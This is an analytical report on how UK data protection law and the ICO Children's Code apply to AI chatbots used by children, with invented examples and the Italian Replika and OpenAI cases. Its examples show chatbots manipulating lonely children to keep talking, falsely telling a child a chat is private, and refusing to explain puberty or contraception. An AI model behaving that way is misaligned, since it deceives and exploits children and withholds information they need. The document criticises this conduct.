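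Article 9 of the UK GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless a listed condition applies. The provider needs one of these conditions as well as the ordinary legal basis that all processing requires. OpenAI relies mostly on its contract with the user and on "legitimate interests", which allow a company to use data for its own reasonable purposes unless people's interests override them. Neither is an Article 9 condition, so the provider has to name one in the DPIA for each use of special category data.

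Explicit consent is the obvious Article 9 condition to consider. A 14-year-old in the UK is old enough to consent to an online service's use of data, but the ICO's updated guidance asks providers to consider whether a child can understand the request, according to the briefing on Mondaq. The child also cannot consent on behalf of a mother or friend whose health the child mentions. UK law has a separate condition for safeguarding children, which could support a filter that looks for signs of self-harm but probably not the training of a general model. For teen safety alerts, OpenAI cites the "vital interests" of the user or someone else. Under Article 9, this condition applies only if the person whose data it is cannot physically or legally give consent, so it is hard to apply to a child who is conscious and using the chatbot.

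A company with an EU assessment should not copy this part of it unchanged. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares the guidance for AI developers and reports that the UK and EU regulators treat special category data differently.

### What is necessary and proportionate

In data protection law, a use of data is necessary only if the provider could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less data or less intrusion. It is proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains. Using the example message to write a biology quiz easily passes both tests. Memory, long retention and training are harder to justify.

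**Memory.** The chatbot needs the earlier part of a conversation to interpret the latest message, but it can test a child on biology without using what they wrote in March. Lasting memory is therefore an extra feature. It may be worth having, because a tutor that remembers which topics a pupil finds hard is more useful than one that starts afresh each time, but that purpose only requires a record of schoolwork. A proportionate memory for a 14-year-old would store the trouble with photosynthesis but not the mention of tablets, and it would show the child what it had stored.

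**Retention.** Under its 18-month default, Google would keep a saved message sent on a child's 14th birthday until the child was fifteen and a half. If a reviewer had read it, Google could keep a copy until the child was about 17. The notice's retention terms set no shorter period for under-18s. With "Keep activity" off, Google stores chats for only 72 hours, which suggests it does not need 18 months to answer questions or deal with immediate safety problems. The longer period needs another justification, such as the child's wish to look back at old revision notes. A provider could delete everything after a few weeks except the notes the child chose to save.

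**Training.** Using the child's message to improve a future model does not help the child with tonight's biology quiz. OpenAI and Google both rely on legitimate interests for training, and the law specifically names children among those whose interests may override a company's. OpenAI's policy has no separate training rule for teenagers. The best argument for training on children's chats is that children write differently from adults, so a safety filter that isn't trained on teenagers' hints about self-harm may miss them. But a provider could meet that need with a small set of chats from children who agreed to take part, or with examples written by specialists. It would be hard to show that training a general model requires every child's chats by default, especially as a company cannot easily remove one child's data from a trained model.

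### Standards that carry over directly

The first standard, the best interests of the child, applies to every decision in the DPIA. The ICO connects it to a range of children's rights, including privacy, play, access to information and protection from exploitation. A chatbot that refused to discuss puberty would be cautious, but it might not serve a child's best interests. To conform, the provider would record how it weighed these rights against each other and against its commercial aims. The provider would fail the standard if it gave teenagers a companion character because tests showed that they came back more often, without considering whether more frequent use was good for them.

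Six other standards need little adaptation.

**Transparency (Standard 4).** Children need a short explanation when each new use of their data begins, as well as a full privacy notice. A chatbot could tell the child when it first saves something to memory and offer to undo it. For 13- to 15-year-olds, the ICO recommends a choice of written, audio or video information, with a full version for parents. Unlike a web page, a chatbot also answers children's questions about privacy, and its answers can be wrong. If a child asks "Does anyone else see this?" and the model replies that the conversation is private when reviewers can read it, the provider has given the child false privacy information.

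**Default settings (Standard 7).** The provider does not have to offer a setting for using data to answer messages, because the service cannot work without that use. Optional uses, including personalisation, must be off by default unless there is a compelling reason in the child's interests. The ICO says it will look closely at any claim that an optional feature is part of the core service. If a chatbot conformed, a 14-year-old's new account would start with lasting memory, training and connected apps all off. Training on a teenager's chats until they opt out, as OpenAI's policy appears to allow, fails the standard unless the company can show such a compelling reason.

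**Data minimisation (Standard 8).** Children should have a separate choice for each optional use of their data. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a case where two uses are bundled. Turning off training in Gemini also means giving up long-term chat history, whereas ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their history. A teenager's account that worked like the Gemini account in the article would be hard to reconcile with this standard. Google already has a separate switch for training on voice recordings, which is off by default, so it could presumably do the same for text.

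**Data sharing (Standard 9).** Sharing includes disclosure to other companies, to parents and to other parts of the same company. Safeguarding is a compelling reason to share, but selling children's data for commercial use is unlikely to be one. If the child asks the chatbot to find a revision guide, a conforming chatbot would send a bookshop the subject and school year but not the sentence about tablets. The risk is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", but such a warning does not excuse the provider. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports the ICO's October 2026 announcement that ten AI developers had changed their data practices, and quotes its representative Richard Nevinson as saying of agents that "autonomy is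 not an excuse for poor compliance".

**Geolocation (Standard 10).** A chatbot can answer a question about the weather from a rough location. Google stores location with Gemini chats only as a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Precise location should be off by default for a child, with an obvious sign when it is on. But according to Google, Gemini may receive a precise location from another Google service even when the user has turned off the precise location setting, which would fail the standard on a child's account. The standard covers only location data taken from the device. If a child types the name of their school, the standard does not apply, but the rest of data protection law does.

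**Online tools (Standard 15).** Children need simple ways to download, correct and delete their data, and to report a concern. At 14 they should be able to use these tools without an adult. A chatbot could have a button beside each reply for reporting that it was wrong or upsetting, with a way to mark the report as urgent. A "delete" button that leaves a reviewed copy in place for up to three years fits this standard poorly. Google says it can no longer find the copy because it has already disconnected it from the account. This may be true, but the child should learn this before the review, not after pressing the button.

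### AI toys and speakers

Standard 14, on connected toys and devices, applies when a company puts the chatbot into a toy or smart speaker, but not when a child uses it on an ordinary phone or laptop. One of the ICO's examples is a talking teddy bear that sends a child's speech to its maker's servers to personalise its responses.

Children of different ages may share a toy or speaker, so its defaults have to suit all of them. The company should explain its data use before anyone buys the device. The device should have a light or similar signal that shows when it is recording, and it should not collect personal data while it is only waiting for its wake word. The toy company remains responsible even if it buys the conversational part from an AI developer.

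Accidental activation is an obvious way for a chatbot to fail a standard. Google says that Gemini can mistake a similar noise for "Hey Google", and that recordings may begin a few seconds before activation. With "Keep activity" on, Google also uses transcripts of accidental recordings to reduce such mistakes. In a child's bedroom, Google could therefore keep part of a conversation that the child never meant to share with Gemini.

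### Profiling and parental controls

The remaining standards are harder to apply because the ICO wrote them with feeds, games and web browsing in mind. Standard 12 covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating characteristics such as a person's interests, health or behaviour. A chatbot that builds a lasting summary of a child's worries and hobbies is profiling the child, though one that answers a single question about volcanoes is not obviously doing so. The provider needs a separate setting for each purpose of profiling, and the ICO does not accept "providing a personalised service" as a specific enough purpose. Behavioural advertising needs its own setting, except on the rare services where such advertising is what the child came for.

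Under this standard, the ICO also holds a provider responsible for "the content you serve to children" on the basis of their personal data. The ICO had recommendation feeds in mind, and some chatbots now have a similar feature. OpenAI may suggest conversation topics based on what a user has previously discussed or saved in memory. To conform, the provider would test these suggestions on accounts with difficult histories and exclude subjects such as weight and self-harm. It would fail if the app suggested a 1,000-calorie meal plan to a child who had asked about dieting the day before. A provider that cannot prevent such suggestions must not profile children to suggest content.

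Standard 11 requires an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring a child. With a linked ChatGPT account, the parent can manage certain settings and receive alerts about serious safety concerns. It is unclear whether this counts as monitoring all the time, because the filter is always running, or only when it sends an alert. The safer interpretation is that monitoring is continuous, so the child should see a permanent sign that the account is linked and an explanation of what triggers an alert and what the parent will be told. The provider would fail the standard if a child first learned about the alerts when a parent raised one with them. The ICO also says that children's expectation of privacy grows as they mature, so an alert suited to an 8-year-old may be too intrusive for a 17-year-old.

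### Standard 5: using data in ways that harm wellbeing

To apply Standard 5, the provider has to consider whether a feature uses the child's data and whether that use is obviously harmful or goes against evidence or official advice.

The ICO applies this in most detail to features that keep children online. In 2019 the UK's Chief Medical Officers called for more research on screen use and advised technology companies to take a precautionary approach and "remove addictive capabilities". Based on that advice, the ICO considers that data-driven features that make it hard for children to leave a service are likely to breach the fairness principle of the UK GDPR. The provider does not have to wait for proof of harm where an official body has formally recommended precaution.

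Some chatbot features fit this description closely. For example, a companion character might store that a child feels lonely at school, then reply to the child's goodnight by saying that nobody at school understands them as well as it does. The provider is using the child's disclosure to make leaving harder. The same applies when a child has not opened the app for two days and the app responds with a notification asking how their biology test went. The ICO says "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" may harm children.

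The standard may also apply to how the provider trains the model. If a provider used children's sessions to train a model to give replies that keep them talking, it would be using their data to extend engagement, even if no reply contained anything personal. To conform, the provider would leave session length and return visits out of the training goals for children's accounts. It would also list every feature that uses a child's data to restart or extend a conversation, and remove those that pressure the child.

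The standard is weaker on bad advice. If a 14-year-old gives their weight and asks how to lose ten kilograms in a month, a reply with a starvation diet is plainly harmful, but the harm comes from the diet and not from any secret use of their weight. Whether such a reply counts as a harmful use of data depends on whether generating it creates a data protection risk. There is also less official guidance. The codes the ICO lists for this standard cover advertising, broadcasting, the press and games, but not generated conversation. The ICO acknowledges that it "does not regulate content" and is not an expert on children's health, so it depends on other bodies to say what is harmful.

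### Standard 6: keeping published promises

Standard 6 avoids this problem because the ICO only has to compare what the provider promised with what it delivers, not decide what a chatbot should tell children. The legal argument is that children hand over their data expecting the service to work as described, so collecting the data may have been unfair if it does not. The ICO applies this to promises about content as well as privacy, so a provider that describes its content as suitable for a certain age needs systems to make sure that it is.

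AI companies have published some specific promises. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI says it will train ChatGPT not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even for creative writing. If a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI says it will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities.

OpenAI could argue that a blog post about its plans is not one of its "terms, policies and community standards". It could also argue that it promised only to train the model in a certain way, not that the training would always work. The first argument is weak because the standard's list of policies is not exhaustive, the ICO's explanation extends to "commitments to users about the content", and parents may well rely on a statement like this. The second argument is stronger, because no training method makes a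 model follow a rule every time. But the ICO expects adequate systems, and says that light-touch enforcement is unlikely to be enough where the risks are high. OpenAI would probably be in breach if it knew about a weakness and left it in place, but probably not because of a single strange reply.

The number of users makes it hard to judge whether a chatbot upholds its published rules. If teenagers raise self-harm in 200,000 conversations a year and the chatbot follows its rule in 99% of them, it still breaks the rule 2,000 times. The ICO gives no acceptable failure rate, so the provider has to set one in the DPIA and defend it. The provider could list each published promise about minors beside the system that enforces it, the latest test result and the person responsible. A chatbot would fail, for example, if it refused to discuss self-harm directly but regularly wrote a detailed scene about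 it when a 14-year-old asked for a short story.

A company's age rules are also promises to its users. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but its policy describes linking to a parent's account as optional and mentions no other check on permission. The ICO could reasonably ask how the company upholds this rule. It has already acted against weak protection of younger children. The Mondaq briefing reports that in February 2026 the ICO fined an online platform £14 million after finding, among other things, that the platform had no lawful basis for using the data of under-13s.

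The main weakness of Standard 6 is that the provider writes the rules. A company that publishes almost no protections for teenagers has less to breach than one that publishes detailed protections, which could encourage lawyers to make the promises vaguer. The standard also doesn't cover whether a rule is good for children. A complete refusal to discuss suicide might leave a frightened child without help, but a provider that applied this rule consistently would still meet the standard.

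### Standard 13: nudges, and replies that prolong a chat

A nudge is a design feature that steers users towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button beside a small grey "no". Standard 13 prohibits nudges that lead children to provide unnecessary personal data or to weaken their privacy protections. A chatbot can nudge with words, by asking for something in a friendly voice when the child is upset and trying again in different words if the child refuses. The ICO warns against exploiting "human affirmation needs" to obtain data, which a flattering chatbot could do.

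A provider could reasonably defend one odd reply by saying that the model generated it and nobody designed it. That defence is much less convincing if tests show that the model regularly behaves this way, because the provider chose the training and the instructions.

Whether the standard covers replies that keep a child talking depends on what the reply is trying to get, as these invented examples show:

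| What the chatbot writes | Standard 13 | Standard 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn on memory so I can be a better friend to you" | Applies: it steers the child towards less privacy | May apply |
| "What else is going on at home?", when the child asked only about fractions | Probably applies: the answer is personal and the task does not need it | Applies only with evidence or advice against it |
| "Shall we do five more questions?" | Does not apply | Unlikely to apply if the child can easily say no |
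| "You told me you have no friends. Stay and talk to me" | Applies only if it is also seeking more data | Likely to apply: it uses stored data to make leaving harder |
| "Please don't go yet", from a chatbot with no memory | Does not apply | Doubtful: it may use no data about this child |

The ICO deals with engagement separately, under Standard 5, which suggests that it did not intend Standard 13 to cover it. Standard 13 could be read more widely, because everything a child types is personal data and any reply that prolongs the conversation collects more of it. But on that reading even an offer of another quiz question would be a suspect nudge, and the word "unnecessary" would have little meaning.

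To conform, a provider would put requests to change privacy settings on a neutral screen outside the conversation, where both choices are equally easy. It would also test whether the model asks for personal details that a task does not need. The first example in the table is the clearest failure, because the chatbot presents a privacy setting as a test of friendship.

The last example may fall outside both standards. A chatbot that begs every child to stay, without using or seeking any information about them, could be as hard for a lonely 14-year-old to leave as a chatbot with a detailed memory. Under Standard 13, the ICO says providers "may also wish to consider" nudging children towards breaks and sources of support, but this is optional.

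## Whether a harmful reply counts as a data protection risk

Standard 2 requires a provider to assess the risks to children "which arise from your data processing". A chatbot that tells a frightened 13-year-old to keep a secret from their parents may do harm, but lawyers can disagree about whether the harm arises from data processing or just from bad advice. If it arises from data processing, the provider has to address it in the DPIA, and the ICO can take action over an assessment that leaves it out. If it doesn't, a provider could write a complete DPIA without mentioning what its chatbot tells children. No UK court appears to have decided the point.

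### The broad reading

Article 35 requires an assessment of the risks to people's "rights and freedoms", not just to their privacy. The ICO explained how it interprets this phrase in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which accepted Snap's revised DPIA for the My AI chatbot.

The ICO starts from Article 1 of the UK GDPR, which since a 2023 amendment has stated that the regulation "contributes to the protection of individuals' fundamental rights and freedoms". One of the regulation's introductory recitals refers to the same rights, "in particular" the right to data protection, which implies that there are others. The ICO concludes that the law protects "the general rights and freedoms of individuals". Another 2023 amendment defines these as the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to in UK law. The ICO therefore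 expects a provider to consider any harm its processing may cause and to refer specifically to the Convention rights.

Besides privacy, those rights include the right to life and the freedom to receive information, and judges have interpreted the right to private life to cover a person's physical and psychological integrity. A reply that encouraged a child to attempt suicide would threaten the child's life, and a chatbot that refused every question about contraception could restrict a teenager's access to information. But the Convention contains no general right to good advice, so a wrong date in a history answer would not count as a risk to those rights. The Convention binds public bodies, not private companies, and the ICO is using it to identify what a DPIA has to protect rather than to make chatbot companies liable under it.

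The EU's data protection regulators were slightly more cautious in their 2017 joint guidelines on DPIAs, which the Code recommends as further reading. They wrote that "rights and freedoms" primarily concerns data protection and privacy but may also involve other rights, such as freedom of speech and freedom from discrimination. The UK courts have connected DPIAs with the Convention at least once. In *Bridges*, a case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that a police force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights and freedoms, because its handling of the right to private life was flawed. The ruling on the DPIA did not concern any right unrelated to privacy.

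The Code supports the broad reading more directly. In it, the ICO tells providers to consider compliance and also "broader risks", including significant physical, psychological or social harm. In Step 5 of the DPIA, the provider must assess whether the processing could "cause, permit or contribute to" thirteen kinds of harm. The table lists them with invented examples of how a chatbot might lead to each one.

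| Harm in Step 5 | Example from a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | It gives a child the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Grooming or other sexual exploitation | Its sexual role-play makes an adult's similar approach seem normal |
| Social anxiety, poor self-esteem, bullying or peer pressure | It writes insults for a child to send to a classmate |
| Harmful or inappropriate content | It describes a killing in detail |
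| Misinformation, or too little access to information | It invents facts about contraception, or refuses to explain puberty |
| Excessive risk-taking or unhealthy behaviour | It praises a child for skipping meals |
| Weaker parental authority | It helps a child hide a new account from their parents |
| Loss of autonomy or rights, including control over data | It persuades a child to let it make their decisions |
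| Compulsive use or attention disorders | It rewards a child for checking in every hour |
| Too much screen time | It runs a role-play story that never ends |
| Poor sleep | It starts a new topic whenever a child mentions going to bed |
| Economic exploitation or unfair commercial pressure | It offers an upset child a paid upgrade |
| Any other significant disadvantage | It writes all of a child's essays, so the child never learns to |

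Only one of the thirteen entries mentions data. Harmful content, misinformation, compulsive use and grooming could all happen to a child because of what a chatbot writes. "Permit" is also a low threshold, because a provider can permit a harm without causing it.

On this argument, generating a reply is itself processing, because the provider uses the child's message to do it. Snap told the ICO that it sent each new My AI query to OpenAI with a number of earlier ones and details such as the user's age group and city. Unlike a film on a video service, the reply does not exist until the provider processes the child's words, so on this view any harm the reply does is a result of the processing.

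Snap took the broad reading in its assessment. The first of the seven risks in the version the ICO accepted was that My AI might give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading responses. Another was that teenagers might rely on it too much for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. The ICO treated this risk assessment as evidence that Snap had complied with Article 35. It had also provisionally criticised earlier versions for ignoring public concerns about generative AI, and had referred Snap to an article on unreliable AI outputs and people relying on them too much.

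In *AI and Big Data* (2018), the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argued that companies should look beyond the traditional concerns of data quality and security and also assess how their processing affects fundamental rights and social and ethical values. He was partly proposing a new kind of assessment, so his argument is better evidence of what he thought DPIAs lacked than of what Article 35 already requires.

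### The narrow reading

The case for leaving replies out can also start from Article 35(1), which requires the provider to assess how its planned processing would affect "the protection of personal data". Rights and freedoms help determine when a provider needs a DPIA and which risks it covers, but the assessment is still about what happens to people's data. The ICO repeated the quoted phrase when it approved Snap's DPIA.

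The Code has the same limit, since Standard 2 covers only risks that arise from data processing. At Step 5, the provider considers whether "the processing" could lead to each harm listed, so the entry for harmful content does not make all harmful content a data protection risk. The entry fits a social media company that uses a girl's viewing history to show her more videos about a dangerous diet, because the company uses her data to choose the videos. A library book describing the same diet could harm her just as much without anyone processing her data. On the narrow reading, a chatbot that gives the diet to anyone who asks is closer to the book.

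A second objection is that Parliament gave Ofcom, not the ICO, the job of enforcing the law on content harmful to children. If every reply were a data protection matter, the ICO could demand changes to what a chatbot tells teenagers about sex, religion or politics simply because their questions were personal data. Parliament did not clearly give the ICO that power, and using it would also affect users' freedom to receive information.

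The ICO's role in the consultation process is poorly suited to harmful replies. Suppose a provider reports that its chatbot will sometimes give dangerous medical advice and that it can't reduce this risk further. The provider must consult the ICO, which can judge the plan only against data protection law. If the provider has a legal basis for using personal data, collects little of it and explains its use clearly, the ICO may have no objection, even though the advice is still dangerous.

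Including every harmful reply could also make a DPIA unmanageable. Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar, warned of a similar problem in *The law of everything* (2018). She argued that the definition of personal data is so wide that data protection law could end up applying to almost everything, with duties that nobody could meet. The people who write DPIAs usually know about privacy and security, not child psychology or toxicology. If they have to assess every bad answer a chatbot might give, they may have less time to find out who reads the children's chats. They may also produce a page on self-harm that looks reassuring but that nobody qualified has checked.

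The Snap decision also gives the narrow reading some support. The ICO had provisionally found three gaps in Snap's earlier risk assessment, all concerning data: advertising to teenagers, large-scale use of special category data, and teenagers' understanding of how Snap used their information. The ICO later approved an assessment that also covered harmful replies, but it did not rule that the assessment would have failed without covering them. It also repeatedly declined to endorse Snap's conclusions.

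### The link between the harm and the data

The two readings partly answer different questions. "Rights and freedoms" determines which kinds of harm count, and the broad reading is clearly stronger on that question. The ICO's reasoning is sound, and the Step 5 list would make little sense if only privacy mattered. But "arise from your data processing" determines how the harm has to come about, which the Snap decision's discussion of Convention rights doesn't address. Serious physical injury is certainly the right kind of harm for a DPIA, but a provider still has to decide whether its use of the child's data led to the injury.

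In *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), Raphaël Gellert concluded that risk in the GDPR is essentially compliance risk: the less a company complies with data protection rules, the greater the consequences for people's rights. On this view, a harmful reply would clearly belong in a DPIA if it resulted from breaking one of those rules. A more practical test is whether the provider could have prevented the harm, or made it less likely, by handling the child's data differently. This test is not set out in law, but it shows quite quickly where the harm is strongly linked to data handling.

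Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot in March that he has thought about hurting himself, and the chatbot saves this to its memory. In June he asks for help with a poem about summer, and the chatbot suggests that he write about wanting to disappear. This reply counts as a data protection risk under both readings. The provider kept sensitive health data for three months and then used it in an unrelated task. Without the memory, the chatbot would probably have suggested an ordinary summer topic, such as the beach. The provider could have prevented the harm by not saving what he said about self-harm, or by using it only to keep him safe.

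The link is weaker if the boy has memory switched off and starts a new chat. He writes that he wants to hurt himself and can't tell his parents, and the chatbot agrees that he should keep it to himself. The broad reading still covers the reply, because the provider used his health data to produce it. But the provider used the message for the purpose he sent it for, and collecting less data would not have helped. More data might have helped, because the chatbot could have encouraged him to talk to an adult if the provider had taken his age into account or run a better safety filter. The ICO accepts that providers may need to process data to protect children from online harms, and says the Code should not stop them if the processing is fair and proportionate.

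The best argument for including this reply is that companies must use personal data fairly. The ICO's general guidance treats a use of data as unfair if it has an unjustified adverse effect on the person. The boy disclosed something sensitive, and the provider's system used it to generate a reply that made him less safe. A lawyer for the provider would answer that the fault lay in the quality of the reply, and that the fairness principle does not make every poor service a data breach. Both arguments are reasonable, but the boy's age and the sensitivity of the data make the argument based on the ICO's guidance stronger than it would be for an adult who got bad shopping advice.

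Many real conversations fall between these two examples. A chatbot without a lasting memory still uses what was said earlier in the current conversation. If the boy mentions self-harm at nine o'clock and asks for the poem at eleven, the chatbot can use his earlier message in much the same way as something it saved in March. The more a harmful reply depends on what the child has already disclosed, the stronger its link to data processing, so a provider that assesses only its memory feature would miss risks that arise within a single conversation.

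The link between a harmful reply and the provider's use of personal data is very weak when any user would have got the same answer. Suppose a girl asks which cleaning products she can mix to whiten her trainers, and the chatbot recommends a combination that gives off poisonous gas. Step 5 includes both physical harm and misinformation, and her question is personal data if the provider can connect it to her account. But nothing about her affected the reply, and no change in how the provider handled her data would have made it safer. The UK GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't cover this error because it applies only to information about people. It would apply if the chatbot wrongly recorded that she had asthma.

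If this harm arises from data processing, so does the harm when a search engine leads her to a web page with the same bad advice, because the search engine processed her question too. Few people would expect a search engine's DPIA to cover the accuracy of the chemistry on every page it finds. A supporter of the broad reading could point out that a chatbot's provider generates the advice itself and that a child is less likely to spot the mistake. These are good reasons to hold the provider responsible, but they do little to link the harm to the girl's data.

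It is safest for a provider to put all three kinds of reply in the DPIA. The ICO has already accepted an assessment that covered harmful responses in general, so including them carries little legal risk, and leaving them out could look like a failure to consider Step 5. But the provider should record how each harm is connected to its use of data, because the safeguards differ. It can fix the summer poem by changing what the chatbot remembers, but to fix the reply about cleaning products it needs a chatbot that gives correct answers.

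### Chats that the provider does not keep

A chatbot usually remains subject to data protection law even if the provider lets children use it without an account or deletes every conversation as soon as it ends. A logged-out user still sends an IP address and device details, which can be personal data, and may type their name or school. The law also applies if the provider deletes a message immediately after answering, because the provider has already used the message to produce the answer.

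These steps weaken the link between the data and the harm. Without an account, the chatbot has no lasting memory from which to bring up an old disclosure, and if chats aren't stored, reviewers can't read them and hackers can't steal them. The scores for data risks in the DPIA should therefore fall. But the chatbot could still tell the boy to keep his thoughts of self-harm to himself or give the girl the wrong advice about cleaning products.

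Holding less data can leave a provider less able to protect children. The provider of a logged-out chatbot doesn't know the user's stated age and can't alert a linked parent. If it deletes every chat, it can't investigate a parent's complaint that the chatbot encouraged their child to stop eating, or notice that a child has come back with the same worry five nights in a row. A provider could reasonably keep a small number of conversations flagged by its filters, for a short period and with strict limits on who can read them. But if its DPIA counted only data risks, deleting every conversation would look like the better choice.

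The clearest gap in coverage is for chatbots that run entirely on the child's phone and send nothing back to the company. The Code covers online services that process personal data. A company that never receives or uses the child's messages can argue that it is not processing them and so does not need a DPIA for the conversations. The same model could give the same dangerous answer on the phone as on the company's servers, but only the server version would clearly be covered.

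### How the Italian regulator has dealt with harm to minors

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against two chatbot companies under the EU's GDPR, on which the UK GDPR is based. Both cases involved risks to minors, but the Garante did not base any breach finding directly on what the chatbots told them.

The first was against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because Replika gave replies that conflicted with the protection due to children. It lifted the order in June on conditions that included adding age checks and planning a way for users to flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them. The Garante therefore used data protection powers to demand a safeguard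 against harmful content.

The Garante Privacy's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), comes close to the broad reading. The Garante found that Luka had exposed minors to risks that data protection law "is intended to limit", including replies unsuited to their stage of development. It cited sexually explicit content and foreign media reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot. It also criticised Luka for not assessing in advance the risks of minors using the service, which is the purpose of a DPIA.

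But the Garante did not find a breach of Article 35. On minors, it found that Luka had no age checks in February 2023, even though Luka said Replika was only for adults. Luka had therefore collected more data than an adult service needed and had failed to build suitable protection into its design. The other breaches concerned Luka's legal basis for using data and its inadequate privacy policy. Luka had sent the Garante a DPIA, but it was undated, so Luka could not use it to show that the company had identified a legal basis before the investigation began.

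The argument about excess data works only because Luka excluded children. A chatbot that openly accepts 13-year-olds needs their messages to answer them, so the same replies would be harder to challenge on that ground. The Garante could still rely on the duty to design a service with suitable safeguards, but would have to explain more directly why an unsuitable reply is a data protection failure.

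Luka had to pay €5 million, according to the Garante Privacy's press release *AI* (2025). The Garante also ordered it to correct the remaining faults and opened a separate inquiry into how it trained its model. Some faults were basic. A child who had lied about their age to register could later enter their real date of birth and keep using Replika, and users could get round the 24-hour wait after a failed age check by using their browser's private mode. Users could flag replies, but the Garante's technical staff could not tell what Luka did with the reports. Luka's appeal against the decision was still pending in May 2026.

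The Garante opened its case against OpenAI after press reports about a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). In that decision, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's appeal, lists the five alleged breaches: failing to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, failing to show a legal basis for training its models, failing to explain its data use properly, having no system for checking users' ages, and failing to carry out an earlier order to run an information campaign. Only the allegation about age checks specifically concerned minors.

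The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead in cases that affect several countries. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the court held that it should have transferred the case to Ireland as soon as the base existed.

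The fate of the allegations is uncertain. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will take them up. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that Ireland's authority depends on OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched, so the judgment may leave the company's earlier conduct beyond any regulator's reach. They have a point, because the court explained why Italy had lost the case but not how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the base existed.

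The Garante's intervention still had practical effects. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI, but credits the Garante's temporary ban in 2023 with changing ChatGPT within weeks. OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. Those changes could reduce the number of children who use a chatbot without protection, but none directly changes what it tells a child.

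The problem that ended the OpenAI case in Rome would not arise in the UK, which left the one-stop shop when it left the EU. The ICO could act against OpenAI's American company, the controller for UK users, without handing the case to Ireland. It would still have to show a breach of the UK GDPR, which would be difficult if any user would have got the same reply.

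## Testing conversations for harm to children

A provider that includes harmful replies in its DPIA has to read what its chatbot tells children, because its description of the data use won't show this. Two chatbots could collect the same message from a frightened 13-year-old, apply the same kinds of filter and keep the chat for the same length of time, yet one might encourage the child to talk to a parent while the other might advise them to tell nobody.

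The Code does not require any particular test, but at Step 5 the provider must assess how likely each harm is, and without tests it would be guessing. The methods range from talking to children before the design is final to monitoring the chatbot after launch. A provider needs several methods because they miss different harms.

### Consulting children, parents and specialists

Consultation is Step 3 of the DPIA. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* lists methods such as feedback from existing users, market research, user testing and contact with children's rights groups. The ICO also recommends independent advice from experts in children's rights and development, which it considers especially important for general services that many children use and for services that use children's data in new ways, and a general-purpose chatbot fits both descriptions.

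The ICO wants the consultation to cover whether children understand how the provider uses their data. A chatbot provider should also ask what children talk to the chatbot about and how they phrase it. Internet Matters did this in June 2025 in four one-hour focus groups with 27 regular chatbot users aged 13 to 17. Its wider research found that children used chatbots to choose what to wear, to rehearse difficult conversations with friends, and to ask about mental health and sex. An assessor who had not spoken to children might test only the obviously dangerous subjects and not how the chatbot helps a child rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend.

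Children are less reliable at identifying harm. In the charity's survey, 40% of those who had used chatbots had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and 36% were unsure whether to be concerned. Teenagers are also unlikely to talk about self-harm in front of a group. Parents may notice that their child is sleeping badly but may never have seen the child's conversations with the chatbot. Specialists can judge whether a reply would frighten an 8-year-old. They can also try to provoke dangerous replies, which a provider could not ethically ask children to do.

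### Turning harms into test scenarios

The assessor next takes each harm on the Code's Step 5 list and writes situations in which the chatbot could cause it. The situations have to differ by age, and the assessor has to decide in advance what would count as a good reply. These invented examples cover three of the harms:

| Harm | Scenario for an 8-year-old | Scenario for a 15-year-old | A good reply |
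|---|---|---|---|
| Too little access to information | Asks where babies come from | Asks how reliable a contraceptive is | Gives a true answer at the right level. A refusal fails |
| Poor sleep | Wants one more story at ten at night | Wants to keep talking at two in the morning before an exam | Helps the child stop, without starting a new topic |
| Weaker parental authority | Asks the chatbot to keep a secret from Mum | Wants help hiding an account from a parent | Respects privacy, but does not help to deceive the parent or promise to keep a dangerous secret |

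Researchers write large numbers of such scenarios in different ways. KORA, a project that publishes child-safety tests of AI, starts with 26 risks and uses a language model to generate hundreds of starting points for each risk and age group, varying the child's motives and vulnerabilities. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), Arif, Borah and Mihalcea instead collected online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions. They rewrote the questions as test prompts, and two reviewers, one of them a child psychologist, checked the prompts. These questions are probably closer than KORA's to what real children ask. But adults can only post about questions they heard, so this method may miss those that children ask a chatbot because they don't want an adult to know.

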